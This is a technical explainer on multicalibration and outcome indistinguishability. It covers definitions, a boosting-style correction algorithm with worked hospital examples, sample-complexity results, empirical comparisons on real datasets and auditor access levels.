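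Some slices have too few members to estimate their rates from limited data. If the predictor uses m different scores, the definition therefore leaves out any score given to less than a fraction α/m of the group. With ten scores and an α of 0.1, it leaves out slices with less than 1% of the group's members, and these slices together contain at most 10% of the group.

Dwork and colleagues considered a rule that is easier for algorithms to satisfy, under which the permitted gap would be α divided by the slice's share of the population. But this rule guarantees very little. For example, if α is 0.1, a predictor could give each person one of ten scores at random. Each slice would then hold about 10% of the population or less, so the permitted gap would be about 1 or more and no slice could fail.

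Recent papers often add up the unscaled errors over all scores in a group and report the total for the worst group, which stops random scores from passing in this way. If everyone's true probability is 1/2 and the ten scores are spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.95, the errors over the whole population add up to 0.25. But in a group with 10% of the population they add up to only 0.025, so group size still affects the total.

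A single distinguisher has an advantage equal to this sum. Gopalan and Hu prove the corresponding fact for ordinary calibration. The expected calibration error is the average distance between a score and the real rate among people who receive it, and they show that it equals the largest possible average of b(p(x)) × (y − p(x)), where b is a function of the score with values between −1 and 1. The best b is 1 at scores that are too low and −1 at scores that are too high. For the swapped predictor, this gives a distinguisher that answers 1 for members of G who score 0.2 and recover, or who score 0.7 and do not. It answers 1 at a rate of 0.075 on real outcomes and 0.025 on simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.05, the sum of the errors at the two scores.

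### Multicalibration and tests that receive the score

The equivalence between multicalibration and sample-access outcome indistinguishability has the same form as the one for multiaccuracy, but the tolerance is much smaller. Dwork and colleagues first round the scores by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into m bins of equal width and replacing each score with the midpoint of its bin, which moves it by at most 1/(2m). With ten bins, 0.72 becomes 0.75.

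For each group and each bin, they then define a test that answers 1 when the person is in the group, the outcome is yes and the score is in the bin. Its advantage is the slice's share of the population times the gap between the slice's real rate and its score. A slice counts only if it holds at least α/m of its group, and the group holds at least γ of the population, so every slice that counts holds at least αγ/m of the population. If all the tests have an advantage of at most α²γ/m, the gap in each of these slices is at most

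(α²γ/m) / (αγ/m) = α,

and the rounded predictor is multicalibrated.

For an α of 0.1, a smallest group of 10% and ten bins, the tolerance is 0.01 × 0.1 / 10, or 0.0001. That is a hundredth of the tolerance for multiaccuracy with the same α and γ, because the smallest slice that counts has a hundredth of the group's members. The swapped predictor's advantage of 0.025 is 250 times the tolerance. But the hospital could not confirm that a better predictor met the standard, because in a population of 1,000 the smallest slice is a single patient. With 100,000 records, the slice would contain about 100 patients, and its estimated recovery rate would still have a standard error of up to 5 points.

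In the other direction, the proof replaces each distinguisher with 2m groups, one for each combination of an outcome and a binned score. Each group consists of the people for whom the distinguisher outputs 1 when given that outcome and score. The distinguisher's advantage is at most the sum of 2m products, one per group. Each product is the share of people who are in the group and have its score, multiplied by the gap among those people.

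Suppose the predictor is multicalibrated for these groups with error α. Then the gap is at most α in every slice that holds at least α/m of the population. For each of the two outcomes, the shares of these slices add up to at most 1, so together they contribute at most 2α. There are at most 2m smaller slices, and each contributes less than α/m because its gap is at most 1, so they also contribute at most 2α. The advantage is therefore at most 4α, and multicalibration with error ε/4 is enough for sample-access indistinguishability at tolerance ε.

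Calibrated multiaccuracy lies between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. It requires calibration over the whole population and the right average prediction in each group. It corresponds to another kind of distinguisher, which calculates how much more a decision-maker would lose by following a benchmark rule than by following the scores. Earlier work had shown that calibrated multiaccuracy is enough to pass these tests. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that a predictor can pass them only if it satisfies a form of calibrated multiaccuracy. Their main condition, a mild one, is that some decision leads to the same loss whether the outcome is yes or no.

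Multicalibration also needs more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures error as the unscaled sum over scores in the worst group. It shows that reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε³ records, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration takes about 1/ε², because a developer can estimate the overall average and give it to everyone. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many records for multicalibration and four times as many for ordinary calibration.

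For a fixed list of groups, the rate returns to 1/ε². The developer can divide the population into cells according to which groups each person belongs to, and estimate an average for each cell. But k overlapping groups can produce up to 2^k cells, so 20 groups may require more than a million averages.

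## How is an indistinguishable predictor built?

Dwork and colleagues give an algorithm that avoids estimating a separate average for every cell. It starts from any predictor, finds a distinguisher that can tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones, and adjusts the scores slightly to weaken that distinguisher. It repeats these steps until no distinguisher in the class succeeds. The procedure is the same whether or not the distinguishers see the scores. It resembles boosting, a standard method that combines many weak rules into a good predictor.

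### One round of the algorithm

The algorithm takes a class of distinguishers and a tolerance ε. The published version starts by giving everyone a score of 1/2, but any starting predictor works, so a hospital could start with the program it already uses. Each round then goes as follows.

1. For every distinguisher A, calculate its advantage with the sign kept: Δ is A's rate of answering 1 on real outcomes minus its rate on simulated ones.
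2. If every Δ lies between −ε and ε, stop and return the current scores. Otherwise choose any A whose Δ lies outside that range.
3. For each person i, calculate h_i = A(i, 1) − A(i, 0), and add (Δ/2) × h_i to the person's score.
4. Raise any score below 0 to 0, lower any score above 1 to 1, and begin the next round.

For a group test, h_i is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. A round therefore moves all the members' scores by the same amount, down if the scores predict too many yes outcomes and up if they predict too few.

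### Why it stops

Groups overlap, so a change that weakens one distinguisher can strengthen another. The process still ends, because every round reduces the average squared distance between the scores and p* by at least a fixed amount, and this distance cannot fall below zero. The proof works even though nobody can calculate the distance.

Write d_i for p*_i − p_i, the amount by which person i's score is too low. A's advantage Δ equals the average of d_i × h_i over the population. A round replaces d_i with d_i − (Δ/2)h_i, and the square of that is

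d_i² − Δ d_i h_i + (Δ²/4) h_i².

Averaged over everyone, the middle term is Δ × Δ, or Δ². The last term is at most Δ²/4, because h_i is −1, 0 or 1. The squared distance therefore falls by at least 3Δ²/4, which is more than 3ε²/4 because the round only happens when Δ is outside the tolerance. Step 4 doesn't increase the distance, because p* lies between 0 and 1 and pulling a score back into that range brings it closer to p*.

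The squared distance is at most 1 at the start and is never negative, so the algorithm makes at most 4/(3ε²) updates, or 13,333 for ε = 0.01. If every score starts at 1/2, no score is more than 0.5 from p*, so the squared distance starts at 0.25 or less and the limit drops to 3,333. These limits don't depend on the number of distinguishers or the complexity of p*.

Step 3 cautiously moves the scores by only half the advantage. Moving them by the whole advantage would guarantee a fall of Δ² per round, a third more than the half step guarantees, but the limit on the number of rounds would still grow as 1/ε².

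### The hospital's scores, round by round

Suppose the class contains one group test for G and one for the majority, the tolerance is 0.01, and the hospital starts from its uniform score of 0.9. For now, suppose also that the hospital knows every rate exactly.

The test for G has an advantage of −0.045, so the first update lowers the scores in G by 0.0225, to 0.8775. The advantage is always a tenth of the gap between G's score and its real rate, and each update moves the score by half the advantage. Each update therefore removes 5% of the remaining gap.

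| Updates for G | Score in G | Gap from 0.45 | Size of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.450 | 0.0450 |
| 10 | 0.719 | 0.269 | 0.0269 |
| 20 | 0.611 | 0.161 | 0.0161 |
| 29 | 0.552 | 0.102 | 0.0102 |
| 30 | 0.547 | 0.097 | 0.0097 |

The majority makes up nine tenths of the patients, so each of its updates removes 45% of the gap, and three updates take its score from 0.9 to about 0.942. Nobody belongs to both groups, so the order of the updates makes no difference. After 33 updates, both tests are within the tolerance and the algorithm stops.

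The average squared error against the outcomes falls from 0.09 to about 0.0685, close to the 0.0675 that the exact group rates would give. But the scores in G are still almost 0.1 too high, and still above the hospital's cut-off of 0.5. Because G is a tenth of the population, a tolerance of 0.01 allows a gap of up to 0.1 in its scores. Each update removes a fixed fraction of the gap, so the scores approach 0.45 from above, and the algorithm stops as soon as the gap is within that limit.

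The final predictor therefore depends on the starting scores. If everyone starts at 1/2, G's score is 0.05 too high and its test has an advantage of only 0.005, so the algorithm never changes G's score. Seven updates bring the majority's score to 0.943. Both predictors are outcome indistinguishable at the same tolerance, but this one gives G's members 0.5 and the other gives them 0.547.

With a tolerance of 0.001, 75 updates would bring G's score within 0.01 of the truth. The extra updates take little computation, but the hospital would have to estimate its rates ten times more precisely, which requires about a hundred times as many records per estimate.

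### When the tests see the scores

The proof deals with one round at a time, so it also covers distinguishers that see the score. These distinguishers run on the current scores in each round. But people's scores change as the algorithm works, so the order of the corrections can affect the result.

The predictor that swaps the scores of G's two halves gives 0.7 to the patients with a 20% chance of recovery and 0.2 to those with a 70% chance. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) describes an established method, MCBoost, which repeatedly finds the group and score with the largest error and changes those people's score to their actual rate. Here it might begin with the patients who score 0.7 and give them 0.2. Everyone in G then has a score of 0.2, but 45% of them recover, so the next correction gives them all 0.45.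 The scores are now calibrated within G, but they no longer separate the two halves, as the original predictor did with the scores reversed. The average squared error in G is 0.2475, whereas exchanging the two halves' scores would have brought it to 0.185.

Jin and colleagues instead correct all the scores in a single step. They fit a sum of small decision trees. Each tree checks two conditions, such as whether the original score is at least 0.5 and whether the person belongs to G, and adds a number to the score depending on the results. Together the trees can make a different correction at every score level for every group, so one fit could exchange the scores of G's halves. Standard software fits the trees by minimising the squared loss. The method also doesn't sort scores into bins during fitting, as earlier methods had to. Binning adds rounding errors and a setting that developers have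 to tune.

If a predictor with a finite number of scores has a multicalibration error above α (the unscaled sum over scores in the worst group), a second fit of the same kind would lower its squared loss by more than α². This guarantees a small error when a second fit can hardly improve the loss, a condition Jin and colleagues call loss saturation. For example, if the possible improvement plus any loss from rounding is 0.0001, the error is at most 0.01. Jin and colleagues don't prove that loss saturation holds, but it did on all their data sets, and a developer can check it by running the method again. Dwork and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need this condition.

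### How many records it takes

In practice the hospital has to estimate each advantage from records of past patients. Dwork and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, to show that about log(N/δ)/ε² records per round are enough for N distinguishers, where δ is the acceptable chance of a bad estimate.

The number of distinguishers has little effect on the number of records needed because it enters the inequality through a logarithm. Estimating the rates on real outcomes to within 0.005, with at most a 5% chance of any failure, requires about 88,000 records for two distinguishers. For 262,144 distinguishers, one for every combination of 18 yes-or-no attributes, it requires about 323,000, less than four times as many. A hospital with 1,000 patients has far too few records in either case.

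The simplest plan uses fresh records in every round, because the scores after an update depend on the records that led to it, and those records no longer give a fair test. For the hospital's 33 updates and the final check, this would take 34 batches of 88,000, or about 3 million records. The total grows as log(N/(δε))/ε⁴, so a tolerance ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many records. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced the number of records needed with methods from differential privacy, which limit the influence of any single record and so let a developer reuse data safely.

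Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, analyse a version of the algorithm with margins for estimation errors. In each round, the algorithm draws a simulated outcome for each record in a batch from the record's current score. It updates the scores only if some distinguisher's estimated advantage is at least 3ε/5. If the estimated rates on real and simulated outcomes are each within ε/5 of their true values, then every update brings the scores closer to p*, and every true advantage is at most ε when the algorithm stops.

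Hu and colleagues also replace the number of distinguishers with a better measure of how rich the class is, the fat-shattering dimension. The number can be infinite even when the groups are simple, as with one group for every age limit ("over 60", "over 60 and a day", and so on), and then its logarithm is useless. For group tests, the dimension is the size of the largest set of people that the groups can split in every possible way. For age limits it is 1, because no such group contains a 50-year-old and leaves out a 70-year-old. They prove that this dimension determines how many records are needed, up to powers of 1/ε, when the distinguishers don't see the score and the developer knows nothing about Nature.

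A developer who already knows how the records are distributed, and knows that p* belongs to some class of predictors, may need far fewer records. A counting argument gives a minimum. Suppose the class contains M predictors, and for any two of them some distinguisher has an advantage of more than 2ε. With n records the developer sees n yes-or-no outcomes, so a procedure can return at most 2^n predictors, and each of these can be within the tolerance of only one of the M. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure therefore needs 2^n ≥ (1 − δ)M, which means n must be at least log₂((1 − δ)M). For a million predictors and a δ of 0.1, that is at least 20 records. Hu and colleagues show that the number of records needed has this logarithmic form, again up to powers of 1/ε.

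They argue that outcome indistinguishability can therefore reduce the data needed, since a developer with too few records to predict everything accurately can choose the distinguishers that matter most. Suppose the developer knows that nobody in one half of the population will have the outcome, but knows nothing about the other half. The developer needs no data if the distinguishers test only the known half, but if they consist of every possible test on the other half, the task is as hard as learning p* there.

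The saving in records depends on p* belonging to the assumed class. If p* may lie outside the class, a common goal is to do nearly as well as the best predictor in it. Removing distinguishers can then increase the number of records needed, even without limit, because the best predictor in the class may pass the remaining tests almost perfectly, a much harder standard for the developer to match.

### The newest figures for multicalibration

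*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* converts earlier results to one measure, the unscaled error in the worst group. The original algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs about 1/ε⁷ records to bring this error down to ε, so halving the error takes 128 times as many records. Methods published in 2022 and 2023 reduced the requirement to 1/ε⁴, and a 2025 algorithm reduced it to 1/ε³.

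The proof that no method can do better uses a population with m types of people, where m is roughly 1/ε. The chance of a yes outcome rises from each type to the next, and each type's chance also has a hidden shift, up or down, of about 1/m. A small collection of groups is enough to force any multicalibrated predictor so close to the true probabilities that its scores reveal the direction of every shift. Detecting a shift of 1/m takes about m² records for each type, so detecting all m shifts takes about m³ records, or roughly 1/ε³.

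The methods that need the fewest records process them one at a time and revise the prediction rule after each. The finished predictor in effect picks one of these rules at random each time it scores someone, so two patients with identical records can get different scores, which a hospital might find hard to defend to them. No one yet knows whether a predictor with fixed scores can be built from as few records.

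*Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) extends the count of records needed to predictors that give several linked numbers, such as the expected length of a hospital stay and how much it varies. For k numbers, where k is at least 2, about 1/ε^(k+2) records are necessary and sufficient, so a pair takes about 1/ε⁴. The number of groups adds only its logarithm divided by ε², which is usually much smaller.

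### Finding a distinguisher that succeeds

These figures do not include computing time. A computer can check every test in every round with two groups, and even with 262,144. But if the collection contains every small decision tree over a hundred attributes, there are too many groups even to list. Dwork and colleagues note that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method can do much better than checking the distinguishers in an arbitrary class one by one.

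Finding a distinguisher that succeeds is as hard as agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that predicts nearly as well as the best rule in a given class, even if no rule in the class is perfect. Suppose half of all outcomes are yes and everyone has a score of 1/2. If a rule guesses the outcome correctly for 60% of people, then testing whether someone is in the group for whom it guesses yes gives an advantage of 0.05. In this setting, the advantage is always half the amount by which the rule's accuracy exceeds 50%. Finding a successful distinguisher therefore means finding a rule that is right more than half the time, and for many natural classes no fast method is known.

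Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that if agnostic learning is feasible for a class of groups, so is multicalibration. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) explains that the algorithms need only a weaker ability, which is to find a rule somewhat better than chance whenever the class contains one that is clearly better. If a learner finds only distinguishers with an advantage of 0.005 when one with 0.01 exists, the limit on the number of updates, which comes from the proof that the algorithm stops, rises fourfold to about 53,000. The same paper cites an argument that calibrated multiaccuracy needs about the same resources as multiaccuracy alone.

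*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) shows that multiaccuracy and agnostic learning are equivalent if the learned rule may guess at random. Suppose an unknown rule in the class determined everyone's outcome, and errors then reversed 10% of the outcomes, so that the real outcomes agree with the rule 90% of the time. If the tests include one for agreement with each rule, the simulated outcomes must also agree with the unknown rule about 90% of the time. Guesses drawn at random from the scores therefore differ from that rule for only about 10% of people, even if no one has identified it.

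A similar link holds for labels that are hard to learn. Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala (2026) prove in *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* that how hard a set of labels is for a class to predict depends on how much noise it takes to make the labels look random to that class.

Developers usually search for a distinguisher with an ordinary learning program, as Jin and colleagues do with their trees. Such a program can miss a distinguisher that exists, so if it finds none, the hospital still can't be sure that no distinguisher in the class can tell the outcomes apart.

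### How large the predictor becomes

The finished predictor is the starting score plus one correction per update, so it must contain the distinguishers that caused the corrections. Dwork and colleagues measure its size by the number of gates, or basic logical operations, in a circuit that computes it. If each distinguisher has at most s gates, an update adds at most 3s gates, which cover two copies of the distinguisher, used to find h_i, and some arithmetic. There are at most 4/(3ε²) updates, so the predictor's size is of order s/ε². At a tolerance of ε = 0.01, this is at most about 40,000 × s gates, however complicated p* is.

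Actual predictors can be much smaller than the bound of order s/ε². In the hospital, the 30 corrections to G's score are all of the same kind, so they combine into one instruction to subtract 0.353 for members of G, and the three corrections for the majority combine into another. The bound holds for distinguishers that see at most the score. If they can also query the predictor or read its code, each update may have to include copies of the whole current predictor, and the size can grow exponentially in 1/ε² or faster.

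## Does it help on real data?

The algorithm can start from any predictor, but how much it can improve one depends on how wrong the original scores were. Hansen, Devic and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) and found that ordinary training often leaves little to correct.

### Ordinary training as the baseline

Hansen and colleagues used five tabular datasets, with one row per person, covering census income, a bank's marketing calls, credit card defaults, mortgage applications and medical visits. For each dataset they chose 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women or married people over 60, each with more than 0.5% of the records. They trained six kinds of model, from decision trees to small neural networks. They then left the scores alone, recalibrated them for everyone at once, or corrected them group by group.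 For the group corrections they ran two methods more than 40,000 times in all. One was the original algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, and the other was a 2023 method that treats the task as a two-player game.

The table gives some of their results for the medical data, which cover about 11,000 people. The error is the calibration error of the worst group, roughly the average gap between score and real rate among members with similar scores. Isotonic regression is a traditional recalibration method that ignores groups and remaps the scores without changing people's order.

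| Worst group's error (overall accuracy) | No correction | Isotonic regression | Original group algorithm | 2023 group algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 (86.4%) | 0.089 (86.4%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.076 (86.4%) |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 (86.6%) | 0.097 (86.3%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.090 (86.6%) |
| Decision tree | 0.166 (85.0%) | 0.186 (83.8%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.155 (82.8%) |
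| Naive Bayes | 0.287 (71.4%) | 0.122 (83.1%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.155 (82.8%) |

For the neural network and logistic regression, no correction improved results by more than the variation between random splits of the data. The original algorithm gives the same figures whatever model it starts from. One of its settings was the share of training records to hold back for the correction, up to all of them. The identical figures suggest that the best setting held back everything, so nothing of the original model remained. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16.9% of the people in this data set have a yes outcome, so answering no for everyone would be right 83.1% of the time. The corrected scores are hardly better, at 83.5%.

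Correction helped most when the model was badly calibrated. Support vector machines, decision trees and naive Bayes models almost always improved by 0.05 or more, although isotonic regression often achieved nearly as much. On the mortgage data even the neural networks improved, by 0.03 to 0.07, possibly because that prediction task is harder. The worst group's error was lowest when Hansen and colleagues held back 40% of the training records for the correction, but accuracy was then about two points lower than when they held back 10%, which gave the highest accuracy.

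Correction also helped larger models on images and text, where there were more training records. The original algorithm lowered the worst group's error in five of six experiments, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that detects cancer in tissue images. In a test on online comments, it lowered the error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression lowered it to 0.032.

Jin and colleagues proved that a model whose squared loss is near the minimum can have little multicalibration error, which helps explain why a good model may need no correction. However, their proof multiplies each group's error by the group's size, so an error of 0.01 by that measure still allows a gap of 0.5 in a group with 2% of the population.

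### How the choice of measure changes the result

The usual way to measure calibration error is to sort people into ten bins by score, compare the average score with the real rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of people in it. In a small group, chance alone produces large gaps. Suppose 20 people have scores spread over the ten bins, two in each, and every score is exactly right. The rate in a bin can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so the average gap is about 0.23. With 2,000 people spread in the same way, it would be about 0.02.

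The choice of bins can also decide which method looks best. On the medical data, the 2023 algorithm lowered the decision tree's worst-group error from 0.261 to 0.156 by the binned measure. By the smoothed measure used in the table above, which replaces the fixed bins with overlapping ranges of scores, the error fell only from 0.166 to 0.155, within the variation between runs. Hansen and colleagues recommend smoothing because the user has no bins to choose, but Tax and colleagues object that it replaces an arbitrary choice of bins with an arbitrary choice of smoothing function.

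Guy and colleagues avoid both choices by using the Kuiper statistic. They list a group's n members in order of score and go down the list, adding up (outcome − score)/n. The statistic D is the highest value of the running total minus the lowest, counting the starting value of 0. It equals the largest total error over any range of scores. For the hospital's predictor that swaps the scores of G's two halves, the total rises by about 0.25 over the 50 patients who score 0.2, because 35 of them recover where the scores predict 10, and falls back to 0 over the other 50. So D is about 0.25, although the group's average score is right.

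To allow for chance in small groups, Guy and colleagues divide D by σ, the standard deviation that the final total would have if all the scores were right:

σ = √(sum of v(1 − v) over the members) / n,

where v is a member's score. They multiply the result by σ₀, the same quantity for the whole population, and report the largest value over all groups, which they call M.

They tested M on census data from 134,094 Californian households, using scores that predicted which households had a tablet computer. The 1,000 groups were randomly generated, some as small as ten households. Isotonic regression lowered M from 0.057 to 0.017. Without the adjustment for noise, the largest D rose from 0.41 to 0.53. That rise doesn't necessarily mean the recalibration did harm, because the groups with those values would have had a D of about 0.2 even with perfect scores.

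Guy and colleagues acknowledge that when the scores are poor overall, the adjustment can hide large errors in small groups. The Californian figures are an example. Before recalibration, M was exactly equal to D for the whole population, so the "worst group" was everybody and M gave no information about any smaller group.

Multiplying the error by the group's full share of the population, as many papers do, hides more of the error. Suppose that 20 of the patients in G form a subgroup H, in which only one recovers, while 44 of the other 80 patients in G recover. One predictor gives the majority a 0.95 chance of recovery and everyone in G 0.45. Another gives the majority 0.93, H 0.05 and the rest of G 0.55. The table compares the two predictors on the majority, H and the rest of G.

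| | Scores 0.95 and 0.45 | Scores 0.93, 0.55 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in any group | 0.40 (H) | 0.02 (majority) |
| Largest gap × share of population | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| M | 0.030 | 0.021 |

A developer who compared predictors by the gap times the share would choose the one with two scores, whose scores for the 20 patients in H are 40 points too high. The predictor with three scores does better on M.

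### Trees without score bins

Jin and colleagues tested their tree ensembles, which correct all scores and groups in a single fit, on six tasks. Three used census data with about 50 groups each. The other three were estimating a person's age from a photograph, classifying skin lesions and detecting toxic comments. They compared the trees with MCBoost and with LSBoost, which repeatedly fits a small model at each score level. They also compared them with a single linear model that makes the predictor multiaccurate. MCBoost and LSBoost need score bins, so the table shows the best result for each over six choices of bins, which slightly favors them.

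| Worst group's smoothed error, not weighted by size | Uncorrected | Multiaccurate | MCBoost | LSBoost | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.291 | 0.169 | 0.239 | 0.144 | 0.089 |
| Toxic comments | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Age from a photograph | 0.111 | 0.048 | 0.106 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.282 | 0.094 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.087 |
| Amount of income | 0.155 | 0.057 | 0.125 | 0.072 | 0.044 |
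| Commuting time | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.059 | 0.055 | 0.032 |

On the three census tasks, getting each group's average right worked nearly as well as the trees. Correcting the scores within each group mattered far more for images and text than for the census data. The census errors look large compared with those of Hansen and colleagues mainly because Jin and colleagues started from linear models, which fitted the census data badly.

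Weighting groups by size can hide errors, as it did for commuting time. The uncorrected model was already about as good as the corrected ones on the size-weighted measure, and Jin and colleagues describe it as leaving little room for improvement. Without the weighting, the trees more than halved the worst group's error.

### Blended training records

Holding back records for a correction leaves fewer for training, which matters most for groups with few records. Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2024), in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All*, asked whether synthetic training records could help instead. They trained neural networks on 80 census tasks, predicting employment and above-median income in the ten most populous American states over four years. They considered up to 81 groups at once, which combined race with disability.

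The simplest method, Mixup, blends random pairs of records. For example, a new record may be a blend of 30% one person and 70% another, in both its values and its outcome. Fair Mixup always pairs a member of a minority group with a non-member, and adds a penalty for unequal treatment of the two. Halevy and colleagues compared each method with ordinary training and scored it by averaging the percentage gain in balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracy on yes cases and on no cases) and the percentage fall in the worst group's multicalibration error.

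| Average gain over ordinary training | Employment, all groups | Income, all groups | Employment, disabled people only | Income, disabled people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 2.9% | 1.2% | −23.2% | 3.2% |
| Fair Mixup (four versions) | −3.4% to −2.3% | −4.3% to −3.3% | 0.6% to 3.8% | −11.9% to −10.1% |
| Group correction | 8.3% | 9.9% | −15.3% | −17.8% |
| Mixup and group correction | 10.4% | 11.6% | −29.3% | −11.4% |

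Every method lost some balanced accuracy, but at most 1.25%. A gain of 10.4% means the worst error fell by a little over a fifth. Group correction did harm when disabled people were the only group. Halevy and colleagues suggest that a fixed adjustment by score did not suit this group because it is large and varied and the ordinary network was already fairly well calibrated for it.

The gains for many groups are harder to trust. Halevy and colleagues measured the worst error as the largest gap between scores and outcomes in any score range of any group, with no minimum size, and included groups with as few as one disabled member in the test data. A single person's outcome is 0 or 1, so even a correct score of 0.5 produces a gap of 0.5. The smallest groups averaged about 30 people before the data were split, so the reported worst error probably includes a good deal of chance variation.

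### Correcting without complete outcomes

All of these methods need the outcome for every record used in the correction. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* shows how to make the correction without all of those outcomes. Suppose the hospital has a sample of patients who recovered, a sample of all patients without outcomes, and the overall recovery rate of 0.9. Of the 900 patients who recovered, 45 belong to G, so the share of all patients who are in G and recovered is 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045. The uniform score of 0.9 implies a share of 0.09. The difference is 0.045, the same advantage that the group test finds when the hospital knows every outcome.

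The method depends on a correct overall rate. If the hospital believed this rate was 0.95, a predictor that gave the majority its correct score of 0.95 would seem wrong, with an advantage of 0.0475.

Futami and Ishida, who developed the method, tested it on four tabular data sets with six kinds of model and ten random seeds. They hid the outcomes in complete records so that they could compare the estimates with the real errors. The estimates were close to the real errors in the setting just described and with two unlabelled samples whose shares of yes outcomes were known. The estimates were less reliable when the data consisted only of yes cases, each with a confidence, probably because a separate model had estimated the confidences.

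Corrections based on incomplete outcomes improved some models trained on complete outcomes. They helped more when the models were also trained on incomplete outcomes, which gave them larger errors to begin with. Even with complete outcomes, correction did not always help, partly because the original errors were small, as Hansen and colleagues had found. In one comparison, Futami and Ishida used complete outcomes to choose the best correction method for each model, which a hospital without complete outcomes could not do.

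### Use in medicine and at Meta

Medical risk scores were an early application. Hansen and colleagues cite a 2019 study of software that selects patients for extra care. The software's scores were calibrated differently for Black and white patients, so a single cut-off could give the two groups different access to treatment. According to Halevy and colleagues, Barda and colleagues (2020) learned group corrections on held-out data and applied them to forecasts of Covid-19 mortality.

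The largest deployment is at Meta, where Tax and colleagues developed MCGrad. It corrects hundreds of the company's models and produces more than a million predictions a second. Engineers specify which recorded features matter but don't list any groups. MCGrad fits decision trees that can split on those features and on the current score, then repeats the process with the new scores. It stops when the loss on held-out data stops falling, and if even the first round doesn't help, it returns the original scores.

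In live tests on 27 models, MCGrad did significantly better on 24 than Platt scaling, a standard adjustment that applies one formula to every score. On another of Meta's platforms, Tax and colleagues compared 120 models with and without MCGrad. The expected calibration error improved for 86% of them, with a median fall of 54%. The log loss, a standard measure of prediction quality, improved for 88.7%, with a median fall of 1.4%. In a tenth of the models, the calibration error rose by about 8% or more. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and mostly found mistakes by engineers, such as using training and test data from different populations.

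All these figures are averages over everyone a model scores. They are good evidence that the correction has little downside and usually improves predictions. But Tax and colleagues don't report production errors by group, so we can't tell whether any minority received better scores.

### Groups that nobody listed

Most of these studies correct for a fixed list of groups and then measure the error on the same groups. Tax and colleagues also measured the error on groups outside the list. They used 11 public data sets, with logistic regression as the original model, and compared the errors on a short list of groups with those on a large collection generated by combining recorded features. They measured error as the worst group's D divided by its σ, which puts it in standard deviations.

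| Average fall in the worst group's error | Listed groups | Generated groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 54% | 56% |
| Tree ensemble of Jin and colleagues | 51% | 12% |
| Original group algorithm | 36% | 1% |
| Isotonic regression | 16% | 10% |

The tree ensemble and the original algorithm, which received the list, substantially corrected predictions for the listed groups but did little for the others. MCGrad did about equally well on listed and unlisted groups. Low error on a fixed list of groups is therefore weak evidence of low error on other groups.

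Tax and colleagues say that their results contradict the finding that isotonic regression often does about as well as group correction. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring gaps in standard deviations, which makes the same gap count ten times as much in a group with a hundred times as many members. The largest data sets here have 3.2 million records. On the medical data, the smallest set, MCGrad lowered the error by only 2.8%, which agrees with Hansen and colleagues' result for logistic regression.

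Even a generated collection leaves out groups too small to measure, and in one widely used census data set, Adult, non-white people were more likely to be in such groups. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) sorted the people in Adult into cells whose members match on every recorded variable. They found 37% of non-white people in cells of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. On Adult and two other data sets, a version of multicalibration that scales the permitted error to the outcome rate still gave predictions that contradicted the evidence for a substantial proportion of subgroups. The comparison by Hansen and colleagues could not have found such failures in cells this small, because its 0.5% minimum excludes groups of fewer than 50 people even in its smallest data set, which has about 10,000.

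## How much of a predictor must an auditor see?

The researchers in these experiments could run each predictor on any record they liked, but an outside auditor often has only what the program's owner hands over. Dwork and colleagues therefore define outcome indistinguishability at four levels, which differ in how much of the predictor the distinguishers can see.

### The medical board

They imagine a medical board that audits a program for estimating patients' chances of surviving for five years. The board acts as the distinguisher, so it receives patients' files with either real or simulated outcomes. The table lists what else the board can see at each level. The last column gives a predictor size, in gates, that is always enough to pass. The size of the largest distinguisher is s, the number of queries each distinguisher can make is q, and O(1/ε²) means at most some constant times 1/ε².

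| Level | What the board sees besides the files | Sufficient size |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | order of s/ε² |
| Sample access | The program's score for each patient in the files | order of s/ε² |
| Query access | The program's score for any record the board submits | s × q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code access | The program's full code | s^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

None of these sizes depends on how complicated p* is. Each level includes the ones above it in the table, since a board that can submit records can submit the patient's own, and a board that has the code can run it. The first two levels amount to multiaccuracy and multicalibration. The hospital example with swapped scores showed what a board gains by seeing the scores.

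A variation on the hospital example shows what queries add. Suppose the members of G are patients with two illnesses at once. Such a patient recovers exactly when two hypothetical patients would both recover, one with the same record but only the first illness and the other with the same record but only the second. The program predicts single-illness patients perfectly, with scores of 0 or 1, but it gives everyone in G a score of 0.45. That score is calibrated within G, so a test that checks only group membership has no advantage, and neither does one that checks both group and score.

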